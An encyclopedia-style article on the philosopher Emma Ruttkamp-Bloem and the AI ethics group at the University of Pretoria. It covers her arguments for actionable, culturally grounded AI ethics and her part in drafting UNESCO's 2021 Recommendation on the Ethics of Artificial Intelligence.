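# Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem and AI ethics at the University of Pretoria

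## The Pretoria AI ethics group and the Centre for AI Research

Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem is a South African philosopher of science and technology. She heads the Department of Philosophy at the University of Pretoria and leads an AI ethics research group there. The group belongs to the Centre for AI Research (CAIR), a South African network with research groups at several universities. AI ethics is the study of how people ought to build, use and govern artificial intelligence. It covers practical questions, such as who should be held responsible when an automated decision causes harm, and more theoretical ones, such as whether a machine could ever be a moral agent.

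Outside South Africa, Ruttkamp-Bloem is best known for her work on international standards. In 2020 UNESCO appointed 24 specialists to draft a text on the ethics of AI, and she was elected their chair, as Engineering News reported in *South African professor elected to chair Unesco expert group on AI*. UNESCO's member states adopted the resulting Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. In 2023 she joined the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI.

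### The network

CAIR began in November 2011 as a joint centre of the University of KwaZulu-Natal and the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR), the state research council. The University of Pretoria credits Tommie Meyer and Deshen Moodley with founding it. According to the CSIR's launch notice, Meyer headed its knowledge representation and reasoning group, and Moodley lectured in computer science at KwaZulu-Natal. Knowledge representation is the branch of AI concerned with writing facts and rules in a formal language, often a logic, so that a program can derive conclusions from them. It is closely related to the logic in which Ruttkamp-Bloem trained, which may help explain how a philosopher came to join the network.

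Four more universities joined in 2015: Cape Town, North-West, Pretoria and Stellenbosch. The CSIR coordinated the enlarged network, and the national Department of Science and Technology paid for most of it under a roadmap for research in information and communication technology.

Published counts of CAIR's universities differ, mostly because the network kept growing. North-West University's *NWU hosts CAIR FAIR 2018* (2018) lists the original five. The University of Pretoria's *UP Philosophy professor joins prestigious UNESCO ethics commission* (2020) reports that the University of the Western Cape had joined by April 2020, bringing the network to six universities with nine research groups. TechCabal's *Built for us, by us* (2025) gives eight universities. Inside Education, reporting remarks by the science minister, Blade Nzimande, gives nine universities and 12 research centres. Nine is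 probably the best current figure, since it comes from the minister whose department funds the network.

Nzimande has put state investment in AI, blockchain and related technologies at R484 million over four years. CAIR's share is less clear, but it must be smaller because that money also supports a separate research platform for digital capabilities.

The CSIR still managed CAIR in 2018, but by December 2025 CAIR's directorate was in the computer science department of the University of Cape Town, TechCabal reported. The directorate mainly planned to establish AI research chairs and train master's and doctoral students. Ethics of AI is one of CAIR's research groups, alongside groups on knowledge representation, adaptive and cognitive systems, and AI for development.

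### Three groups on one campus

CAIR has more than one group at Pretoria. The oldest with a known date is the node in the Department of Statistics, which opened in 2015 with Alta de Waal as its representative and works on data science. The AI ethics group is in the Department of Philosophy, and a third group is in the Department of Informatics. In 2020 the three planned to collaborate under the name FATES-AI, for "fair, accountable, transparent, ethical and sustainable" AI.

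The ethics group must have started between 2015, when CAIR came to Pretoria, and April 2020, when the university described Ruttkamp-Bloem as the group's head. She thanked CAIR at the time for giving her "the space to develop the discipline" in South Africa. She listed her topics as fairness and transparency in the use of data, "artificial" morality in machines, the effects of social robots on human contact, AI and children, and AI and sustainability in Africa. Her profile on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, also lists autonomous weapons.

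Ruttkamp-Bloem has a loose circle of associates and former students. Fabio Tollon, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, has been a research associate of CAIR at Pretoria since 2021, according to Tollon's CV. The post is also listed by Stellenbosch University's *Unit for the Ethics of Technology*. Paige Benton, who works at the intersection of political philosophy and AI ethics, took her doctorate at Pretoria with CAIR funding, according to the University of Johannesburg's *Team & PostGrads*. Her thesis treated "the right" (what people owe one another) and "the good" (what makes a life worth living) as interdependent points on a continuum, whereas the American philosopher John Rawls gave the right priority. She has since taken a postdoctoral post in Johannesburg, where her interests include how the spread of information on social media affects the stability of democracies.

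Other philosophers in the department work on related subjects but are not necessarily members of the CAIR group. The University of Pretoria's *Research Interests and Accomplishments* lists Thando Nkohla-Ramunenyiwa, who supervises work on the ethics of technology in African contexts, and Mpho Tshivhase, who studies personhood and its implications for AI ethics. Tshivhase also works on ubuntu, the southern African ethical idea that a person becomes a person through other people.

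Tollon's research is the clearest example of the philosophy published under the Pretoria affiliation. Much of it concerns moral responsibility, particularly "responsibility gaps", where an AI system causes harm and no human seems to deserve the blame. *Technology and the Situationist Challenge to Virtue Ethics* (Tollon, 2024), which lists CAIR at Pretoria among his affiliations, is instead about how to judge the "soft" impacts of new technology. These are changes in habits, relationships and values, as opposed to measurable harms such as injury or financial loss.

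Judging such changes requires an account of well-being. Tollon defends an Aristotelian, or eudaimonic, account, on which well-being consists in living and acting well, not merely in feeling satisfied. This account assumes that people have fairly stable character traits, which situationists deny. They cite social psychology experiments in which a minor circumstance, such as whether a passer-by was in a hurry, was a better predictor of who would help a stranger than anything known about the person's character. If they are right, a theory of well-being based on character rests on a false assumption.

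Tollon replies to the situationist challenge by granting that people are susceptible to their surroundings and often unaware of it. He adds that a social and technological environment can affect both people's ability to do well and their ability to know whether they are doing well. Situationist findings can then inform how people live with technology. How far this reply works depends on the size of the effects. If people have a real character and surroundings only influence how they act on it, better surroundings can help them live up to it, but if surroundings explain nearly all of how people act, there is little character left to help and the situationist's objection stands.

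### From model theory to AI ethics

Ruttkamp-Bloem came to AI from a more abstract area of philosophy. Her doctorate was in mathematical logic and the philosophy of science, according to her biography at the International Academy for the Philosophy of Science. In her thesis, she used model theory to give a realist analysis of the structure of scientific theories. Scientific realism is, roughly, the view that successful theories describe the world as it is, including the parts nobody can observe. Model theory is the branch of logic that studies how sentences in a formal language relate to the structures that make them true.

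Ruttkamp-Bloem still studies scientific realism, and she examines how machine learning affects the old distinction between discovering a hypothesis and justifying it. Her work on AI ethics ranges from the philosophy of human-technology relations to policy research. The stated aim of the policy research is to produce culturally sensitive policies for trustworthy AI "while aiming for global regulation". Those two aims are in tension, and the tension recurs throughout her work for UNESCO.

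As of July 2026, Ruttkamp-Bloem was professor and head of philosophy, coordinator of Pretoria's degree in philosophy, politics and economics, lead of the Pretoria group, chair of UNESCO's ethics commission COMEST, and a member of a World Economic Forum council on autonomous systems. She lists these posts in *2nd CFP Southern African Conference for AI Research SACAIR 2026* (Ruttkamp-Bloem, 2026), along with a UNESCO Research Chair in AI for Community Resilience, which she had not listed in March. Tollon's CV records about $343,000 in external funding from UNESCO for the research chair, shared with Ruttkamp-Bloem.

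### Where the group meets and publishes

The group runs the AI for Society symposia, a series of one-day meetings founded by Ruttkamp-Bloem and held in different places on different topics. In January 2024 it hosted one in Stellenbosch on AI and agency, with room for 12 papers, according to the PhilEvents listing. The November 2024 symposium was on AI and the military, and Tollon spoke about Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone footage with AI.

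The eighth symposium, in February 2026, was on AI companions, with the University of Copenhagen's Centre for Philosophy of AI as a partner. In *CFA*, Ruttkamp-Bloem (2025) invited work from ethics, law, computer science and political philosophy. Filippos Stamatiou (2026) circulated the programme in *Call for Registration, 8th CAIR/AI4Society Symposium*. It had 11 talks, including one on legal liability for companion chatbots, one on "digital immortality" and three by speakers from Pretoria. The ninth symposium was planned for August 2026, on the promise of an AI utopia. In *Call for Papers*, Backman-Daniels (2026) contrasted the abundance that technology executives predict with critics' description of AI as an empire, and asked how promises of utopia affect the development of AI.

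The larger gathering is the Southern African Conference for Artificial Intelligence Research (SACAIR), an annual meeting for all branches of the field. The organisers date the series to 2019 but call the 2026 edition the seventh. They probably count from 2020, since Tollon's CV lists the 2019 meeting under another name, the South African Forum for Artificial Intelligence Research. Pretoria's three CAIR groups won the bid to host the 2020 conference. Ruttkamp-Bloem and de Waal sit on the six-member steering committee, and Tollon has helped organise the philosophy and law track since 2023.

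Ruttkamp-Bloem (2026), in *Call for Papers*, sets out how the conference divides submissions:

| Track | Discipline | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional, symbolic and data-driven AI | Computer science | Full papers |
| Socio-technical and human-centred AI | Information systems | Full papers |
| Responsible and ethical AI | Philosophy and law | Full papers or extended abstracts |
| Inter- and trans-disciplinary AI | More than one | Full papers, with a written case for why the work crosses disciplines |

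The separate track matters because specialists in each discipline review its submissions, so a philosopher's argument does not have to qualify as a contribution to computer science. Topics in the philosophy and law track include data ethics, machine ethics, social robots, neuroethics, AI and the law, and responsible governance. Authors in this track may submit an extended abstract of at least 1,500 words instead of a paper of 12 to 15 pages. Accepted abstracts are presented as talks but not published in the proceedings.

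The best full papers go into a Springer series that South Africa's Department of Higher Education and Training accredits as a journal. Papers that reviewers liked but thought less mature go into an online volume, and these also count towards the subsidy that the department pays universities for research output.

SACAIR is an important venue for the group, but most of the group's work seems to appear elsewhere. Tollon's CV lists 17 journal articles, a few of them forthcoming, and two papers in SACAIR proceedings, from 2021 and 2022. He has spoken at the conference every year since. He, at least, uses it mainly to try out ideas in front of colleagues and publishes the finished papers in journals.

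The organisers scheduled the 2026 edition for 30 November to 4 December at a resort in Zimbali, KwaZulu-Natal, with the theme "Power, Justice, and the Governance of AI". The University of Cape Town's *AI at the Edge* describes a more technical theme for 2025, the use of AI in fast-changing settings with few resources. The 2026 call is openly political. In it, the organisers say that a few corporations and states have disproportionate influence over AI, that the harm from failures of governance falls mostly on those least able to bear it, and that African countries are adopting systems largely developed elsewhere. They ask computer scientists for tools to audit and certify AI systems, and philosophers to clarify the values that policy should be based on.

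### The university's newer institute

The University of Pretoria also has its own AI institute, the African Institute for Data Science and Artificial Intelligence (AfriDSAI), which the computer scientist Vukosi Marivate led at first. According to the university's *AfriDSAI*, the institute aims to correct Africa's underrepresentation in AI, especially in language and vision systems, and its research covers healthcare, agriculture, education and climate resilience. IT-Online reported that Google gave the institute $1 million to fund fellowships and research and to promote ethical and inclusive AI.

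The Pretoria group is separate from AfriDSAI. CAIR is a national network that depends mainly on state money, while AfriDSAI belongs to one university and has raised money from industry. Ruttkamp-Bloem is the main link between them. She was a faculty fellow of AfriDSAI in December 2025 and a senior faculty fellow by March 2026, and she organises the AI for Society symposia on behalf of both. Their interests also overlap, since building language tools for African users soon raises the questions about data and fairness that the ethics group studies.

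### COMEST and the force of a recommendation

Her most senior international post is chair of COMEST, the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology. UNESCO set it up in 1998 to study ethical questions and give advice, but it cannot make rules. Its 18 members come from science, law, philosophy and other fields. According to Sorbonne University, UNESCO's Director-General appoints them as individuals, so they do not speak for their governments.

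Ruttkamp-Bloem joined in 2020, served as rapporteur for a time, and became chair in 2023. Her membership runs to 2027, according to UNESCO's (2024) list for the 2024–2025 term. Four of the 18 people listed come from African countries (Malawi, Morocco, South Africa and Zimbabwe). She said on her appointment that her focus was always to have an African voice heard in discussions of the values that guide science.

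The Recommendation has more authority than advice from COMEST, because governments adopted it, but it is not a treaty. UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of its member states, can adopt a recommendation by a simple majority. A convention needs a two-thirds majority and binds the states that ratify it. States do not ratify a recommendation, but they are expected to put it before their own authorities and report on what they have done. A government that does nothing faces no legal penalty. The Recommendation can therefore bring about change only through national laws, budgets and institutions, and the people who work in them.

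## Ruttkamp-Bloem's argument for AI ethics that changes practice

By 2020, companies, governments and professional bodies had published well over a hundred sets of AI ethics guidelines. In *The quest for actionable AI ethics*, Ruttkamp-Bloem (2020) objected that these documents seemed, on the whole, to have no significant effect on how people build and use AI. She warned that if this continued, trustworthy AI would become "nothing more than a nice ideal". In much of her later work, she tries to explain why guidelines fail and what would make them "actionable", her word for ethics that changes what developers, companies and states do.

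Other evidence mostly supports her starting point. *The rise of checkbox AI ethics*, a review of the field, reports low rates of adoption. It cites a count by AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, which found practical enforcement mechanisms in only ten of more than 160 guidelines. The others may still have had some effect, since engineers sometimes follow advice that nobody enforces.

### Virtue ethics and AI ethics capital

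Ruttkamp-Bloem proposed that AI ethics should become multidisciplinary research on concrete problems and a "dynamic system" built on virtue ethics, which starts from people's character and habits rather than from rules or consequences. Virtue ethics is probably attractive here because habits adapt. A developer who habitually asks who might be hurt by a product will keep asking when the product changes, whereas a rule written for last year's product may no longer apply. Ruttkamp-Bloem wants every "AI actor" to take responsibility for their own actions and hold others accountable. The term covers anyone involved at any stage of a system's life, including companies and end users.

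She calls the intended result AI ethics capital, meaning the knowledge, skills and competencies of the individuals who build and use AI in a country. These drive people's ethical habits and inform the country's guidelines, which help people live well alongside the technology. A country has little AI ethics capital if it copies a good law from elsewhere but has few engineers or officials who understand that law. Since this capital grows or shrinks over time, she concludes that regulation should scale to what each country can manage. However, her definition does not include a way to measure this capital, so it is hard to tell whether a country's has risen.

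Her papers seem to have drawn few direct replies in print, but writers with similar views have raised problems that apply to her argument. Thilo Hagendorff, an AI ethicist who also builds on virtues, connects honesty with transparency and responsibility with accountability. But according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, he thinks these basic virtues alone do not make AI ethics actionable, so he adds "second-order" virtues that help people act on them. The situationist objection that Tollon tried to answer is another reason to doubt that virtue alone is enough. An honest engineer may work for a firm that profits from concealment, and the firm's incentives may then determine what happens.

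### Why she calls AI ethics "Cartesian"

At SACAIR 2021 she discussed the vocabulary of AI ethics. In *Re-imagining Current AI Ethics Policy Debates*, Ruttkamp-Bloem (2022) called the field "deeply Cartesian", especially in policy-making. The philosopher René Descartes separated the thinking mind from the physical world. She argues, roughly, that AI policy similarly separates a self-contained human, whose values are already settled, from a machine that the human merely uses.

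She cites the philosopher Andy Clark against this picture. He holds that minds extend beyond the skull, so that someone who relies on a notebook to remember things is thinking partly with the notebook. Peter-Paul Verbeek and Olya Kudina give technology a more active role, because they think devices help shape what people perceive and value. Verbeek's best-known example is the ultrasound scan, which shows a fetus as a possible patient and so gives expectant parents decisions that earlier generations did not face.

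She develops the concepts of "extended moral agency" and "moral affordance" from these ideas. An affordance, in the psychologist James Gibson's sense, is an action that a thing makes possible for someone, as a chair makes it possible to sit. A moral affordance is then presumably an opportunity for moral action that a technology creates or removes.

If she is right, regulators should ask how a system changes its users as well as whether it meets a list of requirements. A companion chatbot could pass every test for accuracy and privacy and still change what its users expect of their friends. But in 2020 she wanted all actors to answer for what they do, which is harder if part of the agency belongs to a device. She would need to explain why extended agency does not widen the responsibility gaps that Tollon studies.

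### Epistemic injustice and the harms of AI

In her 2023 chapter on AI ethics in Africa, Ruttkamp-Bloem gives a more political explanation of why guidelines fail. She begins by separating moral problems, which concern the right thing to do, from ethical problems, which concern how best to work out a solution. Culture and circumstances influence which of several ethical systems people choose. Principles can therefore fail because a country lacks electricity, schools or internet access, or because its people do not recognise their own values in the principles.

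She also argues that Africa will get the full benefit of AI only if people fully adopt it, and that they will fully adopt it only if they trust it. The second claim is probably too strong, since people often use services they distrust when they have no alternative. Still, her argument explains why she treats exclusion from the debate as a practical problem as well as an insult.

She describes that exclusion using the British philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of epistemic injustice, which means wronging people as knowers. Testimonial injustice occurs when a listener believes a speaker less than they should because of prejudice. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when a group lacks the concepts to make sense of its own experience or explain it to others. For example, before the term "sexual harassment" existed, women who suffered it had difficulty saying what was wrong.

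Ruttkamp-Bloem connects these wrongs with two kinds of harm that the AI researcher Kate Crawford distinguishes. An AI system causes allocation harm when it withholds an opportunity or resource, such as a loan. It causes representational harm when it reinforces the subordination of a group, for example by repeating a racial stereotype. Ruttkamp-Bloem suggests that testimonial injustice and representational harm reinforce each other, and that hermeneutical injustice and allocation harm do too, especially if unequal access to good education counts as an allocation harm.

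*Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (Amugongo, Bidwell and Mwatukange, 2025) mentions an incident that shows how the loop between testimonial injustice and representational harm might work. An image generator produced pictures of baboons when given African names, but not when given English ones, and the person who noticed was African. Suppose the developers had consulted few Africans, or had discounted what they said, so nobody tried African names before release. The system then repeats an old racist insult. People who see the images may take Africans a little less seriously, including those who report the fault, and the next system goes out with as little testing.

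Nobody has measured this loop, and Ruttkamp-Bloem writes only that an analysis of social systems "may very well show" it. Missing testers plausibly lead to offensive output, but the claim that offensive output then reduces African researchers' credibility needs evidence, such as a change in how reviewers or funders treat them.

Another possible explanation is that poverty, visa rules and scarce computing power keep Africans out of conferences and African data out of training sets, without either problem making the other worse. Ruttkamp-Bloem partly accepts this, since she traces the exclusion to deeper structural injustice. She recommends more diverse technical teams, easier travel and more invitations to African speakers. These measures would reduce the harm from AI systems if the loops are real, but otherwise they would probably do less than money and infrastructure.

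### Ethics dumping

Ruttkamp-Bloem accuses transnational technology companies of "ethics dumping" when they move core operations to countries with weak AI regulation. The European Commission introduced the term, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi applied it to AI in 2019.

She gave examples in *Trustworthiness of AI is mainly a socio-technical concept*, an interview with the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch institute that studies technology and society. UNESCO was still preparing the Recommendation at the time. She said that companies developing self-driving cars, which she did not name, used people in West Africa to label traffic data in sweatshop-like conditions. These workers were paid almost nothing and would never have access to the technology. She also described a digital doctor app, first used in Tanzania, that took almost two years to become useful there because all its data came from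 the Global North (broadly, the richer countries). The labelling work fits her definition of ethics dumping, whereas the app is an example of a different failure, exporting a product without adapting it.

*Ethics dumping in artificial intelligence* extends the charge to people who write guidelines. Vague principles written without local participants can act as an "ethics buffer", which signals good intentions but leaves users with most of the burden. This argument supports her complaint about guidelines, but it could also apply to international texts she helped write.

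### Persons, rights and duties

Many Western writers on AI ethics start from human rights. Ruttkamp-Bloem doubts that an individualist account of human rights will make sense everywhere, though she does not reject human rights themselves. The individualist account holds that people have rights simply because they are human, and that rights come before duties. She argues that much African political thought gives duties a larger role because it has a different idea of what a person is.

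She draws mainly on the Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye, who defended a "moderate" communitarianism in 1997. Gyekye holds that people are social by nature, that they do not choose communal life, and that their relationships help make them who they are. The common good therefore consists of goods that everyone needs, such as peace and dignity, and is more than the sum of what individuals happen to want. Gyekye gives the individual and the community equal moral status. Individuals have rights, but these come with responsibilities, and nobody may exercise their rights in ways that compromise social values such as harmony and solidarity.

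The South African philosopher Motsamai Molefe gives duties still more weight. For Molefe, people attain personhood by developing virtues directed at the needs of others, and the resulting duties take priority even over rights. Society must provide the basic goods that a dignified life requires, because people cannot attain personhood without them. Molefe contrasts this "maximalist" view with a "minimalist" one, in which rights protect each individual's ability to choose and pursue a life of their own.

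The three positions would probably lead to different policies. Suppose a hospital wants to train a diagnostic system on its patients' records. A regulator who puts individual rights first would ask whether each patient agreed. Gyekye would keep patients' right to refuse, but expect them to consider the neighbours the system could help. Molefe would start from the duty to meet those neighbours' need for care.

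A relational approach need not weaken protection. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) points out that data about one person affects others, so one person's permission is not enough. Amugongo and colleagues note that some research ethics protocols in southern Africa already require the community's consent before the individual's.

Ruttkamp-Bloem's account of rights also emphasises duties. In April 2024, she told TUM IEAI, an ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, in its *Reflections on AI* that people have ethical entitlements which place positive duties on governments and everyone else involved in AI. In a talk described in the institute's *The right to mental integrity*, she said that AI ethics should protect freedom from manipulation, among other things.

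"African ethics" is a loose label. The Nigerian political scientist Claude Ake held that African thought contains no individual rights, only communal duties, while Kwasi Wiredu, Thaddeus Metz and Bernard Matolino accept individual rights to varying degrees. Ruttkamp-Bloem describes these views as a continuum and admits that it is risky to generalise about the continent. An official asked to respect African ethics would therefore need to know which view was meant. She also notes that Western communitarians such as Charles Taylor and Michael Sandel reject the individualist account. These concessions do not undermine her narrower point that people who draft AI policy should not take the priority of the individual for granted.

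### Culture as interpreter, law as limit

Ruttkamp-Bloem proposes that culture should "perhaps" be the "global calculus" for AI ethics, meaning that each community would draw on its culture to interpret shared values and put them into familiar terms. Ubuntu is her main example. In the Rathenau Instituut interview, she explained it as "I am because we are" and concluded that anyone who denies another person's dignity denies their own. Masakhane, a grassroots network that builds language technology for African languages, lists ubuntu among its principles, along with African control over data. Ruttkamp-Bloem compares these principles with the values common in Western AI guidelines and finds considerable overlap, for instance between ubuntu and solidarity. She regrets that the negotiators of UNESCO's text replaced the phrase "living in harmony", which drew partly on ubuntu.

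She insists that interpretation must stay within international law. This protects her from the charge that her view would let any government excuse abuses as local custom, but it also limits the role of culture. Where a communal duty conflicts with an individual right in a treaty, the right takes precedence, even if Molefe's theory implies otherwise. Culture can influence how people explain a value and how much weight they give it in cases that the law leaves open, which is a smaller role than "global calculus" suggests.

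In her first reply, she writes that interpretation does not make values "relative to absurd degrees", because people in different traditions can still understand one another. She told TUM IEAI that people in a collectivist tradition will explain privacy differently from those in an individualist one but can take it just as seriously. Her second reply describes AI ethics as a "first kind of flag" for human rights violations, a warning that can come before the law addresses a technology. These replies work well for new problems that the law does not yet cover, but they help less when a community and a court disagree about an existing right.

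### What trust means to African AI professionals

A survey by Amugongo and colleagues is relevant to her theory, although they did not set out to test it. In 2023 they questioned people with a professional or educational interest in AI, mostly through workshops in Namibia and Ghana. They received 166 responses and removed nine from people who had not grown up in Africa. The remaining 157 respondents came from 25 African countries, and 46 worked outside the continent. The questionnaire had 36 questions in English, most of them on a five-point scale.

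Most respondents agreed that the communities they grew up in guided their values. They overwhelmingly agreed that people must always consider their families, neighbours and colleagues, because "no one makes it on their own in life". These answers fit Ruttkamp-Bloem's account, but opinion was divided on a second statement, that "every person has the right to do whatever they want in their life" without considering how the community might judge them. In South Africa 53% of respondents agreed, as did 55% in Namibia, while 52% in Nigeria, 60% in Ethiopia and 83% in Zambia disagreed. Many people evidently hold both communal and individualist views.

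Trust also varied with where people lived. Of the 111 respondents living in Africa, 76 trusted AI used by a local doctor or in a national hospital, compared with 16 of the 46 living elsewhere. When respondents defined trust in their own words, many mentioned goodwill and mutual obligation, but none mentioned bias, which is central to Ruttkamp-Bloem's account of harm.

These results are only a rough guide, because some of the national groups may have had as few as five members and 90% of respondents had university degrees. The survey also had no comparison group from outside Africa, so it cannot show that the communal answers are distinctively African. It does give some reason to doubt a simple contrast between communal Africa and the individualist West.

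### Algorithmic colonialism and future generations

Ruttkamp-Bloem's more recent work is about ownership and power. In her chapter of *Trustworthy AI*, edited by Eke, Wakunuma and colleagues (2025), she adopts the term "algorithmic colonialism" from the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane. Birhane argues that technology companies seek the kind of control colonial powers once had, but through commercial products they present as solutions to social problems. Ruttkamp-Bloem adds her own reading, suggesting that profit is a by-product and that the companies' core aim is to gather information that informs political power. The simpler explanation, that companies gather data because it makes money, accounts for much of the same behaviour.

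She also redefines a trustworthy AI practice as one that protects and benefits the communities whose data it uses. These "data communities" include any group that a system sorts people into, such as a bank's clients or a hospital's patients, so one person can belong to several. She combines data justice, which examines how such sorting distributes benefits and harms, with design justice, which puts affected communities in charge of design. Her practical proposals include treating internet access as a basic digital right and having communities assess a system's effects throughout its life.

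In the chapter, Ruttkamp-Bloem also calls for a boycott of the "Big Tech business model" in Africa. She does not rule out collaboration with the North, provided Africans keep ownership of their data. Lack of money makes a boycott difficult. She acknowledges that most African investors cannot pay for data centres, so governments turn to large technology companies or to China. Even AfriDSAI, her own university's institute, has taken money from Google. She also warns that some governments could use "data sovereignty", a state's authority over its people's data, as a pretext for restricting freedom of opinion.

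Ruttkamp-Bloem concedes that the most important criticism of her strategy is practical, and names political will as the biggest obstacle. She answers that community-led AI could bring more stability than quick economic gains, and that "success" should mean benefit to data communities. This may be a good standard, but it does not explain how governments would pay for infrastructure such as data centres.

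Ruttkamp-Bloem's argument draws its urgency from intergenerational justice, the question of what people owe to later generations. Decisions about AI now will shape the world today's children will live in, and Africa has the youngest population of any continent. She expects young Africans to make up 42% of the world's youth by 2030. UC Riverside's *Responsible AI* (2025) announced a May 2025 talk in which she planned to combine intergenerational justice with data and design justice.

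### AI safety and human-level AI

AI safety is the effort to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. In an undated talk, *What gives the Ethics of AI its Bad Name?*, Ruttkamp-Bloem proposed separating AI ethics from AI safety while keeping the two connected. How closely they should connect depends partly on how capable AI systems become.

In April 2024 she told TUM IEAI that the biggest misconception about AI was that "we are already at human level AI" or very close to it. She thought this belief put dangerous pressure on companies and universities to adopt the technology. Her example was the promise that generative AI would transform African education. Children in rural areas might have no access to it, and those with access might have no teacher to help them judge its answers.

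She was right that human-level AI had not arrived in April 2024, but later progress counts against her view that it was not close. By late 2026, AI systems had settled famous mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They still fell short on much of the paid work that professionals do, but it was no longer a misconception to think that human-level AI was close.

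Her warning about schools does not depend on her forecast, since a better model is no use to a child without an internet connection. Her 2025 chapter depends on the forecast more, because in it she treats talk of progress towards artificial general intelligence mainly as hype that brings technology companies data and revenue. Companies do profit from such talk, but it could still be true. Her own principles give her a reason to take AI safety more seriously, because the communities with the least say in how AI develops would have little protection if a powerful system went wrong.

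## Drafting UNESCO's Recommendation, 2020 to 2021

Ruttkamp-Bloem was still developing this theory when she began work on the Recommendation. UNESCO's General Conference had commissioned it in November 2019, giving the Director-General two years to prepare an international standard on the ethics of AI. The technical basis for that decision was a preliminary study by COMEST, which she had not yet joined.

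### The expert group and its chair

In March 2020, the Director-General appointed the expert group's 24 members from every UNESCO region. They worked online because of the pandemic and wrote their first version in about six weeks. They began with a background paper for the group, UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), which proposed three foundational values: human rights, leaving no one behind, and protection of the environment. The paper also had a section on making principles actionable, so Ruttkamp-Bloem was not the only person to bring that idea to the work.

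The experts were free to decide the content and structure of their draft, but governments would negotiate and agree on the final text. They also had to write collectively, so their chair could not settle the wording alone. Her formal powers were mostly organisational. She and the group's bureau, a small committee of officers, agreed meeting dates with UNESCO. BONews reported that other UN bodies would send her their joint comments on the first version. She told Engineering News that the bureau's main task was to find efficient ways to include every member's expertise.

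A chair who helps combine 24 people's contributions may have more influence than these rules suggest. But the drafts are unsigned, so it is hard to tell which ideas were hers. One may appear in the first version, where the experts called trustworthiness "a socio-technical concept", almost exactly the phrase she used in her interview with the Rathenau Instituut.

### From first version to adoption

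The experts completed UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020) in May. From June to August UNESCO collected more than 800 responses online and held regional meetings with over 500 participants, while partner organisations ran workshops for about 500 more. The consultation produced more than 50,000 comments. The experts had only a few weeks to revise the text, so they are unlikely to have discussed each comment separately.

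The expert group finished its revision, UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), in early September. After that, the group had little control over the wording. UNESCO sent the draft to governments, and 48 member states and two observers replied with written comments. In January and February 2021, UNESCO's secretariat, rather than the expert group, worked these comments into a new draft.

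Government negotiators then met online in April and June 2021, chaired by Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) is the main record of their work. They covered so little of the text in April that they held 12 extra days of consultations, in which they discussed more than 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs. Representatives of 102 member states took part in the two sessions. The United States, which was not a member at the time, attended as an observer.

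The negotiators approved UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) on 25 June. According to UNESCO's published text (2021), the General Conference adopted the Recommendation on 23 November 2021. All 193 member states approved it, according to UNDP's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025).

### How the Recommendation is built

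The Recommendation has three layers. The first consists of four values, which are broad ideals:

- human rights and human dignity
- a flourishing environment
- diversity and inclusiveness
- peaceful, just and interconnected societies

The Recommendation turns these ideals into ten more definite principles, such as fairness, privacy, transparency and human oversight. It then sets out what governments should do in eleven policy areas: ethical impact assessment, governance, data, international cooperation, the environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication and information, the economy and labour, and health.

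For example, respect for human rights is one of the Recommendation's values. Under the principle of responsibility and accountability, someone must answer for any decision that relies on an AI system. Under the first policy area, governments should therefore set up procedures to identify a system's risks to people's rights. When values or principles conflict, officials should judge the case in its context, and any limit on human rights must be lawful, necessary and proportionate.

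The drafters chose not to define AI, because a definition would have to change with the technology. They described AI systems broadly, as systems that process data "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour". This was sensible, since the description also fits the chatbots that became popular after 2021. The experts had written "technological systems", but some negotiators asked whether AI systems were really socio-technological, so the states deleted "technological".

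### Oversight, legal personality and surveillance

On human oversight, the states agreed that people may choose to rely on an AI system because it works well, but that such a system "can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability". It should always be possible to trace responsibility to a person or to an existing legal entity, such as a company. They also agreed that, "as a rule", "life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI ...". This wording leaves room for exceptions, perhaps for a missile defence system that has to react faster than a person can.

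The first version had no clause on life and death decisions. In September 2020 the experts added one saying that a human should make the final decision, and in 2021 the states extended it to decisions that are hard to reverse. Global Partners Digital (GPD), an organisation that works on human rights and digital policy, thought the clause was still too narrow and wanted human oversight wherever an AI decision could have legal effects or serious consequences for human rights. The clause might not cover a decision to stop a family's welfare payment, for example, because an official can reverse it later, but the family may lose its home in the meantime.

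The states also agreed that "AI systems should not be given legal personality themselves". Legal personality lets a company own property, sign contracts and face lawsuits. If an AI system had it, the people behind it could try to shift the blame onto a machine with no money to pay compensation. The experts had opposed legal personality since the first version. Japan commented that governments should leave the question open, since there was no international consensus and it might matter in future, but most states wanted to keep the clause.

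The Recommendation's best-known provision is probably its statement that "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour and treating them better or worse as a result. Neither of the expert group's 2020 drafts contains this sentence. GPD welcomed it as new in August 2021, so it probably entered the text during that year's negotiations. Governments agreed to a stricter rule here than the experts had drafted. The rapporteur's report does not identify the state that proposed it.

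### What happened to "Living in harmony"

The background paper's three values did not include harmony. The experts added "Living in harmony" in their first version, and Ruttkamp-Bloem has explained that the idea was to bring in ubuntu along with Eastern philosophies such as Buddhism and Taoism. She saw it as concrete proof that the Recommendation was global. The wording changed twice:

| | May 2020 | September 2020 | June 2021 |
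|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the value | Living in harmony | Living in harmony and peace | Living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies |
| Who is connected | "all humans" | "all living creatures", and nature | "all living creatures", and nature |
| The "greater whole" to which every human belongs | "diminished when others are diminished in any way" | Same wording | "thrives when all its constituent parts are enabled to thrive" |
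| Where solidarity leads | Not mentioned | "consensus with others and harmony with the natural environment" | "care for others and the natural environment" |
| What AI should not threaten | "harmonious coexistence" | "harmonious coexistence" | "coexistence" |
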